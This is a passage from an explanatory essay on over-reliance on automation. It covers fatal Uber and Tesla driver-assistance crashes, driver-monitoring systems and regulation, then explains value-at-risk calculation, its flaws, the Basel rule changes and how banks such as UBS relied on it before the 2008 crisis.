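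That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. That is close to the average takeover time in the experiments, so a half-attentive driver might also have braked too late.

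The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A phone can distract any driver, but her record supports the NTSB's explanation. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, which hardly anyone would do while steering by hand.

The NTSB gave her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had removed some protections and neglected others:

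- In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet.
- Its software switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
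- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, even though they usually looked only after someone had reported a problem.
- It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

A second person in the car, Volvo's automatic braking or regular checks of the video of operators might have saved Herzberg. Uber had good reason to know that operators used their phones, yet it had left an operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

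### A Tesla that left its lane

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla Model X steered out of its motorway lane on Autopilot. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, the car entered the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit ramp, sped up to about 71 mph because it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and struck a concrete barrier's crash cushion. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. Huang had probably been playing a game on his phone, and he did not brake or steer away.

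He had previously complained that Autopilot steered towards the same spot, so a general belief that the car was infallible can't explain his inattention. Knowing about a fault also doesn't help a driver who is not looking when the car reaches where it occurs.

The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on it. It also found that Tesla's method of monitoring drivers was ineffective. Huang's injuries were worse because highway officials had not repaired the crash cushion after an earlier collision.

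### How a car checks its driver

Uber's camera only recorded the operator, whereas a *driver monitoring system* is supposed to detect inattention while there is still time to act. No sensor can measure attention directly, so carmakers measure something that usually accompanies it.

For years Tesla monitored drivers by measuring torque, the twisting force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. If the car detected no force for some time, it displayed a warning. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions owners who fooled the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver can also avoid the warning by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

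A gaze camera is harder to fool. It films the driver's face, usually in infrared so that it works at night, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. If they turn away from the road for too long, the car gives a warning. But a driver who stares straight ahead while planning dinner gets no warning. In the laboratory, people have similarly looked directly at a faulty gauge and missed the fault.

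How long a camera waits before warning the driver also matters. The Tempe operator's last downward glance began about six seconds before impact, so a camera set to warn after five seconds would have sounded an alarm at about the time she looked up. Only seven of her 23 glances in the final three minutes lasted three seconds or more. A camera with a five-second limit could still have helped earlier in the trip by interrupting the 26.5-second glance and perhaps making her put the phone away.

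Most systems start with a warning message, then add chimes or vibration, and finally slow the car. A driver can stop the sequence at any stage by touching the wheel or glancing up, and then go back to using a phone. To deter this, some carmakers add a *lock-out*, which makes the automation unavailable after a driver has ignored too many warnings. Its effect depends on how long it lasts, and in 2019 a Tesla driver could end one by shifting into park and back into drive.

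### Whether monitoring works

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. Among other things, it checked whether each system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, escalated its alerts quickly, and locked out drivers who persistently misused it. One system, on the Lexus LS, was rated "acceptable", two were "marginal", and 11 were "poor", including both of Tesla's. The ratings are based on what the IIHS thinks should work and don't measure how many crashes each design prevents.

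In a trial that the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2021, volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, those using a Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggering nearly 3,900 attention warnings. For about half the warnings, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but were applying too little force to prevent the warning. After the first week, warnings escalated beyond the first stage far less often. The drivers had learned to respond promptly, as the designers wanted, but not necessarily to pay attention; some did other things between warnings and nudged the wheel when one appeared.

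The effect on crashes is even less clear. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissans with partial automation crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used it. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explained the difference.

### The 2023 recall and what followed

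In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added more checks on drivers, and suspended Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough information, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. That is nearly twice the average time drivers need to take over, so the main problem in these crashes was probably that drivers weren't looking, rather than that they reacted slowly. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system they could use so freely.

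It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and because drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. It later cited 20 such crashes. Some crashes would happen among two million cars even if the update had helped a great deal, so judging whether it worked requires comparing crashes per mile before and after.

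Regulators have since investigated systems that monitor drivers more closely. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera tracks their gaze. In January 2025 NHTSA stepped up an investigation opened after two BlueCruise cars struck stationary vehicles at night in 2024, killing three people. It found that the system was designed not to respond to some stationary objects above 62 mph, to prevent false braking, so drivers had to catch hazards that the car might ignore. Prosecutors charged one of the two drivers with drink-driving offences, and a gaze camera cannot reliably detect drunkenness.

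In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that also handles city streets, had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes. The investigation was partly about whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. Driver monitoring can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it can't help much if the car suddenly makes a wrong move at a junction.

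A crash in China in March 2025 shows how little time a driver may have to react after an alert. Three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at a closed motorway lane. According to the company's timeline, the car warned of an obstacle, the driver took over about a second later, and the car crashed within the next few seconds. China's industry ministry then told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise assistance systems. In Europe, the 2026 protocols of the car-testing programme Euro NCAP gave more weight to driver monitoring, including systems that continuously track eye and head movements.

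### Who is responsible

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV at about 60 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee had done much of what Tesla told drivers not to do. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, and he was using Autopilot on a type of road that the instructions excluded, although the car had let him switch it on there. Marquette University Law School reports that the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in the three months he had owned it. One lock-out came on the day of the crash, and an expert for the plaintiffs argued that a longer one would have prevented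 the crash.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on McGee, who had settled separately. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total, so the size of the award is a poor guide to how the jury divided the blame.

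Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the company had given extensive warnings. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general wants that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, and that Alabama and Georgia joined his brief. The victims' side argues that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

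The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sides with carmakers in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road would cause false stops, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. It warns that a company may leave out a safety feature altogether if adding one exposes it to claims that it should have added more.

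The point about false stops is fair, since Uber and Ford both limited automatic braking for the same reason. The point about industry custom is weaker. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera that tracked the driver's gaze and a restriction to mapped, divided highways, so two of the three features were practical, even if rare. Super Cruise would not have been available on McGee's road, so he would have been steering by hand. The main question is whether he would still have bent down to look for his phone. Drivers without any automation do such things too, but McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

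Warnings alone are a weak defence when a company can see that drivers ignore them. A driver who has read the manual knows he must watch the road, but knowing this does not make him able to do so for an hour when nothing happens. But a driver can easily avoid bending down to search the floor at 62 mph, which is not a lapse of vigilance. Dividing responsibility between McGee and Tesla fits these facts better than assigning it all to either. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

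Critics also blame the name "Autopilot". In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system with that name, compared with a third or fewer for each of four rival names. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's use of the name was misleading, and Tesla has since stopped using it in its marketing there.

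Changing a system's name may not change drivers' behaviour much. In a 2022 IIHS survey of owners, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", but General Motors advertised the system as hands-free, and its users could travel for miles without touching the wheel.

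## How value-at-risk is calculated and what it leaves out

A driver can check a car that steers itself by looking at the road, but a bank manager can't check a risk report this way, because nobody can observe the probability of a future loss. The manager has to rely on a statistical model. Its usual output is *value-at-risk* (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10m, its model gives a 99% chance that the bank will lose no more than $10m over the next day.

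More exactly, let *L* be the loss over the period, with a profit counting as a negative loss. VaR is a quantile of the distribution of *L*:

VaR at level α = the smallest amount ℓ for which the probability that *L* > ℓ is at most 1 − α.

At the 99% level, this amount separates the worst 1% of outcomes from the rest. The bank should therefore expect an *exception*, a day when it loses more than the VaR figure, about once in 100 trading days, or two or three times a year. The figure marks only where the worst 1% begins, although the name "value-at-risk" suggests a limit on what the bank could lose.

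### Three methods

The simplest method assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time, and the average return over a single day is usually small enough to ignore. For a $100m portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1%,

one-day 99% VaR = $100m × 0.01 × 2.33 = $2.33m.

Banks often get a ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, or about 3.16, which here gives about $7.4m. This method assumes that daily returns are independent and equally variable. Their variances then add up, so the ten-day variance is ten times the daily variance and the standard deviation is √10 times as large. If losses tend to follow losses, as they may when many banks are selling the same assets, the ten-day figure will be too low.

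*Historical simulation* replaces the bell curve with a record of past market moves. A bank might take the last 500 trading days and note how much each share price, interest rate and exchange rate moved each day. It applies each day's moves to its current portfolio and ranks the 500 hypothetical gains and losses that result. The 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because five of the 500 results, or 1%, are worse. The method has an advantage over the bell curve because it includes extreme days as they happened. But the result depends on a handful of days, and the method cannot produce a one-day market move worse than any in the record.

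In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the bank chooses a probability distribution for market moves, including how they tend to occur together. A computer draws perhaps 10,000 random sets of moves from it and revalues the portfolio for each. The 99% VaR is the loss that 100 of the 10,000 results exceed. This method suits options, whose value can change much faster as a share price moves further. It can also generate combinations of moves that have never occurred. More draws make the calculation more precise but don't correct a badly chosen distribution.

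### The choice of past data

All three methods normally use past data, and the bank has to decide how far back to go and whether recent days should count for more. Suppose the $100m portfolio's daily standard deviation is 0.5% throughout a calm year, then jumps to 2% when markets become turbulent. From the first turbulent day, the correct 99% VaR is $4.65m. The table shows the average estimate under the bell-curve method for a bank that weights the last 250 days equally, and for one that gives each day 94% of the weight of the day after it.

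| Turbulent days so far | VaR with equal weights | VaR with more weight on recent days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.16m | $1.16m |
| 20 | $1.73m | $3.97m |
| 125 | $3.39m | $4.65m |
| 250 | $4.65m | $4.65m |

On the first turbulent day, both banks have a 28% chance of losing more than their VaR, although they expect a 1% chance. After 20 days, the first bank still has a 19% chance. The second bank's estimate rises faster, but it also falls faster when markets settle. After 20 calm days it is down to about $2.7m, while the first bank's is still about $4.5m. If the turbulence then returns, the first bank is less likely to lose more than its VaR.

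These estimates also affect how much a bank can hold. A trading desk with a VaR limit of $5m could hold about $430m of these assets at the end of the calm year, but only about $107m once its estimate had fully adjusted to the turbulence. It would have to sell three-quarters of its holdings in a falling market. Other banks with similar limits would be selling too, which could push prices down further.

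*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) argues that every statistical model in common use has a basic weakness. The models treat an extreme event as something that strikes markets from outside, although market participants partly create it by reacting to one another. Crises are also so rare that the data often contain no event of the kind the model is supposed to estimate.

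### How much the methods disagree

Danielsson and colleagues measured how much VaR estimates vary with the method used. They applied six common methods to the shares of large US-listed financial companies from 1970 to 2012. The methods included historical simulation, equally weighted and recency-weighted averages, and *extreme value theory*, which fits a curve only to the largest losses. For each share on each day, they divided the highest of the six VaR estimates by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 would mean that all six methods agreed.

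The average ratio was 2.26, so one method might give $2m where another gave $4.5m. The estimates differed more when markets were volatile, especially in crises. For a typical company, the largest ratio at any time was 7.62, and in the most extreme case it was 71.43. No method consistently gave the highest or lowest estimate, so a bank could not choose one that was always the most cautious.

The ratio compares only the two most extreme estimates, so it makes the disagreement look larger than a comparison of typical estimates would. It also doesn't show which method was right. Banks hold many assets, and the methods may agree better on a mix of assets than on a single one. For the S&P 500 share index, the average ratio was only 1.76. Even so, a manager who compares two reputable models in a quiet month will probably find that they agree, and may take this as evidence that either would be reliable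 in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues warn of this false confidence, though they consider the problem less serious when the models are used for their original purpose, managing day-to-day risk.

### Losses beyond the threshold

VaR can also mislead when the model is exactly right. Suppose a trade, such as selling insurance against a rare event, gains $0.4m on 99.3% of days and loses $50m on the other 0.7%. It makes about $47,000 a day on average (0.993 × $0.4m − 0.007 × $50m). But the large loss happens on fewer than 1% of days, so it lies beyond the 99% threshold, and the 99% VaR is minus $0.4m, which means a gain.

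VaR would be the same if the large loss were $500m, though the trade would then lose money on average. A trader whose only limit is on VaR can therefore stay within it by taking positions that rarely lose money but lose a lot when they do. A manager who sees no loss in the report and does nothing makes an omission error, even though the software has worked correctly. The Asiana crew had a similar problem with an autothrottle that worked as Boeing had designed it to.

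Now suppose the bank makes two such trades, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one suffers its large loss is

1 − 0.993² ≈ 1.4%.

This is more than 1%, so the large loss now falls inside the threshold. In nearly all of these cases, one trade loses $50m and the other gains $0.4m, so the joint VaR is $49.6m. Spreading money over independent trades normally reduces risk, but here it raises VaR, which showed no risk for either trade alone.

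A bank can't add up the VaR figures of its trading desks and treat the total as an upper limit on the whole bank's VaR. Philippe Artzner and three other mathematicians made this a central objection to VaR in 1999, arguing that a sound risk measure should never give a combined portfolio a higher figure than the sum of the figures for its parts. VaR meets this condition when returns are jointly normal, which is one reason the problem is easy to overlook.

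*Expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst given share of cases, meets the condition and takes the size of large losses into account. For one of these trades, the worst 1% of days consists of the 0.7% with the large loss and another 0.3% with the usual gain, so

expected shortfall = (0.7 × $50m − 0.3 × $0.4m) ÷ 1 ≈ $34.9m.

For the two trades together it is about $49.8m, less than twice $34.9m, so combining them reduces the measured risk.

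### From one bank's report to international rules

VaR spread quickly in the 1990s. Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, wanted a short summary of the bank's risks every afternoon, and VaR could express the risks of very different positions as one amount of money. In 1994 the bank published its method and the required data for free under the name RiskMetrics, so other banks no longer had to develop a system from scratch. RiskMetrics used the 94% weighting in the table above for daily estimates.

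Two years later, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national regulators to adopt, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Banks had to calculate a 99% VaR over ten days, using at least a year of data, and generally hold capital of at least three times their average VaR. For the $100m portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1%, that minimum would be about $22m.

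The multiplier gave some protection against errors in the model. But a lower VaR estimate now reduced the capital a bank had to hold. This gave banks a financial reason to prefer models that produced low figures, so regulators needed a way to check the models.

### Checking the figures against results

Regulators check VaR by *backtesting*, which compares each day's estimate with the profit or loss that followed. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions, or days when the loss exceeds the estimate, in 250 trading days. The 1996 Basel rules sorted the results into three zones.

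| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Effect on the capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | It stays at 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | It usually rises, by between 0.4 and 0.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | It rises to 4, and the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty |

A year is too short to separate good models from bad ones reliably. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance alone. A model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what it should be, still has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. Even a year without exceptions doesn't establish that a model meets its 1% target, because it gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250).

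Backtesting can detect the error in the calm-year example, but only after the bank has lost money. The bank that weighted all days equally would have about five exceptions in its first 20 turbulent days. The basic test treats five exceptions in a month the same as five spread over a year, though five in a month are much stronger evidence that the model has not kept up with market conditions. Danielsson and colleagues similarly criticize backtesting in practice because it tends to focus on how often exceptions occur and neglects such clustering. They add that a model can pass one statistical test easily and fail another.

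Backtesting also counts a loss slightly above VaR the same as a loss of 20 times VaR. The trade that loses $50m on 0.7% of days would produce an average of 1.75 exceptions a year, fewer than expected from an accurate model, and the model would have about a 97% chance of staying in the green zone. Backtesting therefore cannot correct a manager's belief that VaR is the most the bank could lose.

### Why regulators chose expected shortfall

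After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, regulators reconsidered their use of VaR. *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009), the British financial regulator's report on the crisis, called for a several-fold increase in trading capital and a fundamental review of the market-risk rules, including their reliance on VaR. *Value at risk* (Sollis, 2009) argued that serious weaknesses in banks' main methods of calculating VaR had contributed to the crisis. Its simple numerical examples can demonstrate these weaknesses, but not how much of the crisis they caused.

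The Basel Committee first added a second figure, *stressed VaR*, which banks calculate with data from a year of severe market stress. This addressed the problem of relying on data from calm years, but it still didn't measure losses beyond the threshold. In 2013 the committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, also calibrated to a period of stress.

The lower percentage keeps the two measures close when returns are normal. A normal variable's expected shortfall is its standard deviation multiplied by the height of the bell curve at the threshold and divided by the share of cases beyond it. At 97.5% the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations and the height there is 0.0584, so for the $100m portfolio

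97.5% expected shortfall = $1m × 0.0584 ÷ 0.025 ≈ $2.34m,

compared with a 99% VaR of $2.33m. The difference grows when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies. Under one widely used alternative, Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a portfolio with the same standard deviation has a VaR of $2.65m and an expected shortfall of $2.82m, which is still only about 7% more. For the trade with the rare $50m loss, the change is much larger, from no loss to about $13.7m. (The worst 2.5% of days includes more ordinary gains than the worst 1%, which is why this is less than $34.9m.)

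Expected shortfall depends on the same data and models as VaR. If a bank used historical simulation over the past 250 days, there would be a 17% chance that none of those days included the $50m loss, in which case the expected shortfall would also be a gain. Using data from a stressed period helps only if the portfolio would have lost heavily in that period. An average of the few worst cases is also harder to check than a count of exceptions, and banks under the new rules still backtest with VaR.

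Danielsson and colleagues found that the results of the six methods differed about three times as much on average under the 2013 proposal. Most of the increase came from using overlapping periods, such as days 1 to 10 and then days 2 to 11, so one very bad day could appear up to ten times. Because this is a fault in how the proposal used the data, it is not a reason to prefer VaR to expected shortfall.

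### The rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee adopted the new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016 and published a revised version in January 2019. Its members initially agreed to apply them from 2022. Canada and Japan have since applied them, but by early December 2026 the EU, the UK and the US had not yet made expected shortfall binding for bank capital.

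The EU is due to start applying the Basel III market risk rules on 1 January 2027, after two postponements. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), it will soften the rules until the end of 2029, mainly because other countries, above all the US, are late or plan to deviate from the standard. Banks whose capital requirements would rise may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, so at first the new measure will change how these banks calculate their capital requirements more than how much capital they need. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* made the relief conditional on neither the European Parliament nor the Council objecting.

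The EU relief also weakens a new check on the models. The Basel standard requires each trading desk to show that its risk model produces gains and losses close to those from the bank's full pricing system. This test can expose a model that leaves out something the desk's profits depend on, even in a year without large losses. The Commission will use the test only for monitoring during the three years, because desks have failed it for reasons that may be unrelated to faults in their models. The test needs repair if it fails sound models, but until then a desk that fails because its model really is incomplete can also keep using that model.

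HM Treasury confirms that most of the new rules apply in the UK from 1 January 2027, but those for internal models start a year later. Banks that already have permission to use internal models keep it until then, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026), so they can continue to use VaR to calculate their capital requirements through 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, proposed the delay to allow more time for international coordination, because the banks that use these models mostly trade across borders.

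US regulators proposed their version in March 2026. It would replace VaR with expected shortfall and take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). On that timetable, US banks would switch in mid-2027 at the earliest.

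Many banks may never calculate capital from expected shortfall, because the new rules also contain a standardised approach, in which regulators set the formulas and risk weights. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the US proposal makes this approach the default and allows internal models only with approval, desk by desk. Bautzer's *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (2026) reports that the European Commission describes the use of internal models under the new rules as very limited worldwide so far, and that the Commission's temporary relief has done little to encourage them in Europe. A standardised formula leaves a bank less room to choose a model that gives a low figure. But if the risk weights are wrong for some kind of asset, every bank that uses the formula will make the same mistake.

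## How banks relied on value-at-risk before 2008

By 2007 a large bank typically used one VaR model to limit what its traders could hold, inform its managers, calculate its capital and describe its risks to investors. A wrong assumption in the model therefore affected all four uses, and the people responsible for each could suppose that someone else had checked it.

*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) describes how a value-at-risk system works. Computers collect every trade, and staff then *map* each position, which means replacing it with a few prices or interest rates whose past movements the model can use. A large bank has to take this shortcut because it can hold several million positions, many with no price history. The model then estimates the distribution of profits and losses.

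| Stage | What the bank does | What someone could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Staff choose market prices to stand in for each security | Does the security behave like its stand-in when prices fall a long way? |
| Desk limits | Traders may hold positions up to a set VaR | How big is the position in dollars? |
| Daily report | Managers see one VaR for the whole bank, after gains and losses offset each other | Which large positions add almost nothing to the figure, and why? |
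| Capital | The bank multiplies its VaR to find the capital it needs | How far could the assets fall before that capital ran out? |
| Public disclosure | The bank publishes its VaR and often its exceptions | Has the model changed, and is the number of exceptions plausible? |

A manager could ask any of these questions without understanding the mathematics. But a mistake in the mapping is hard to notice later, because a position with little modeled risk barely shows up in the daily report.

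### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

Banks' VaR figures began to fail noticeably in the third quarter of 2007, when the market for US mortgage securities seized up. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, lists VaR exceptions, the days when losses exceeded VaR, at five banks. Three of them used a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on one day in 20, and two used the stricter 99%. The last column assumes about 63 trading days in the quarter.

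| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions in the quarter | Exceptions expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | About 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | About 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | About 3 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| UBS | 99% | 16 | Fewer than 1 |

Lehman's three exceptions are what an accurate model would produce, although the article treats all of these results as signs of trouble. By chance alone, Goldman's model would have had five or more exceptions about one time in five, and Bear Stearns's would have had ten or more only about once in 900 such quarters. Chance cannot explain the results at the two Swiss banks. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would change its models to allow for assets falling together.

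Lehman went bankrupt a year later. A count of exceptions covers only daily trading results, so it reveals little about whether a bank can keep borrowing or what its unsold property is worth. *Exceptions to the rule*, also from *Risk*, concludes that exceptions are no use for predicting which banks will fail.

The 16 exceptions at UBS were its first since 1998. In the eight years from 1999 to 2006, an accurate 99% model should have produced about 20, and the chance of none was roughly one in 500 million if the days were independent. So the model had been wrong for years, but having too few exceptions caused no alarm and could be mistaken for proof that the model was good. Banks also often compared VaR with total trading revenue, including fees and commissions. If a desk with a VaR of $10m earns $5m a day in fees, its positions have to lose more than $15m before the bank records an exception.

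Jorion reports that UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007, when it should have had two or three. All of them came in the second half of the year, after the losses had begun. UBS disclosed 50 more in its 2008 annual report, and explained that its model responded slowly when markets became volatile because it used five years of data. Campbell found in *The risk of value-at-risk* that both VaR and exceptions rose sharply at the world's leading banks that year.

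### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?*, Kevin Dowd and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if returns followed a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations would occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years. A loss of 25 standard deviations would occur on one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

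Bad luck is therefore not a credible explanation for a 25-standard-deviation loss. Even someone who had put the chance that the model was wrong at one in a million would have to conclude, after a single such day, that it was. Under Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for more frequent extremes, a loss of that size would come about once in 2,100 years, though several in a row would still be extremely unlikely if the days were independent. The estimate of the standard deviation may also have been out of date. If the true figure had risen tenfold, the loss was really 2.5 standard deviations, which would be expected about once in 160 days.

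Viniar was explaining losses at Goldman's quantitative funds, which picked shares by computer, and he was probably speaking loosely. His remark is poor evidence about the bank's own VaR, which had an unremarkable five exceptions that quarter. Many funds held similar shares, so when some sold, prices moved against the rest. A model built on each fund's past returns could not account for this.

### UBS and its top-rated securities

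UBS lost far more than most of its competitors. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's summary of its investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), puts the bank's write-downs in 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion. About half came from one kind of security, the *super-senior* slice of a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO).

A bank creates a CDO by pooling debts, here mostly securities backed by US home loans, and selling claims on the pool in slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses and the super-senior slice takes the last. If the super-senior slice is the top 60% of a pool, it loses nothing until the pool has lost 40% of its value. It loses 17% if the pool loses half its value, and a third if the pool loses 60%. A history of small losses therefore does not show how much the slice could lose.

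Rating agencies gave these CDO slices their top grade, AAA, and UBS mapped them to the yields of ordinary AAA company bonds. Jorion calls this "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". A sound company does not usually lose a third of its value because house prices fall, so the bonds behaved like the CDO slices only while house prices were rising.

UBS also hedged many of these positions, but traders typically bought protection on only 2% to 4% of a position's value, according to the bank's report to its shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. They chose that amount because past price movements suggested that it was enough, and they then counted the position as fully hedged. If a $1 billion position with 3% protection fell by 30%, the bank would lose $300m and recover $30m from the protection.

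The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS treated its super-senior slices as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in its main internal risk reports. Senior managers saw only net figures, which left out hedged positions. By the time the crisis broke, UBS held super-senior slices with a face value of $50 billion, of which it had bought $20.8 billion from other banks.

The rating, the hedge and the VaR all depended on a period in which US house prices had not fallen nationwide, so they only appeared to be three separate reasons for confidence. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake when they plotted GPS positions on a paper chart and took the chart as confirmation of the positions.

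Ratings also misled UBS in a case that had little to do with VaR. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the shareholder report on the bank's reserve of assets to sell in an emergency. After UBS's credit department downgraded Japan in about 2002, the unit that ran the reserve had to cut its holdings of Japanese government bonds and started buying US asset-backed securities. By June 2007 it held about $30 billion of these securities and assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It could not sell them on those terms, and UBS wrote off almost $2 billion.

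There were several chances to look past the reports:

- Most business lines had no ceiling on the face value of these holdings, which would have worked even if the model was wrong.
- In March 2007 a risk committee turned down, for the time being, a proposal for firm limits on the size of the balance sheet.
- Internal auditors pointed out that a top-rated CDO slice can deteriorate quickly as the slices below it disappear. The committee asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's positions, but the results came after the crisis had begun.
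- UBS's own researchers published gloomy work on the mortgage market, including a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?"

The warnings were weaker than they look in hindsight. The researchers did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses, so a conscientious manager could have read everything they wrote and still kept the $50 billion.

In early 2008 UBS removed US mortgage positions from its daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said that VaR did not adequately measure the risks in such illiquid positions. That was true, but removing the positions also meant that VaR figures published afterwards covered less of the bank than earlier ones.

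### Firms that looked at more than one number

Some firms with similar models lost much less. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) uses interviews by regulators from five countries to compare practices at 11 large banks and securities firms. Firms that avoided the worst problems used a wide range of risk measures and could quickly change the assumptions behind them. They shared information across departments, and their senior managers used their own judgement about what complex securities were worth. Other firms kept large super-senior holdings that "far exceeded the firms' understanding" of the risks.

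The regulators already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, so they could easily have seen good management wherever results were good. They also finished the report before the crisis ended, as the letter presenting it states. A firm that seemed prudent in early 2008 might not have seemed so that autumn.

*Risk Mismanagement*, Joe Nocera's 2009 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, reports that Goldman's mortgage business lost small amounts of money ten days in a row in December 2006. Viniar called a meeting of about 15 traders and risk managers. They spent about three hours reviewing the firm's positions, using VaR as one of several measures, and decided to reduce its exposure to mortgages.

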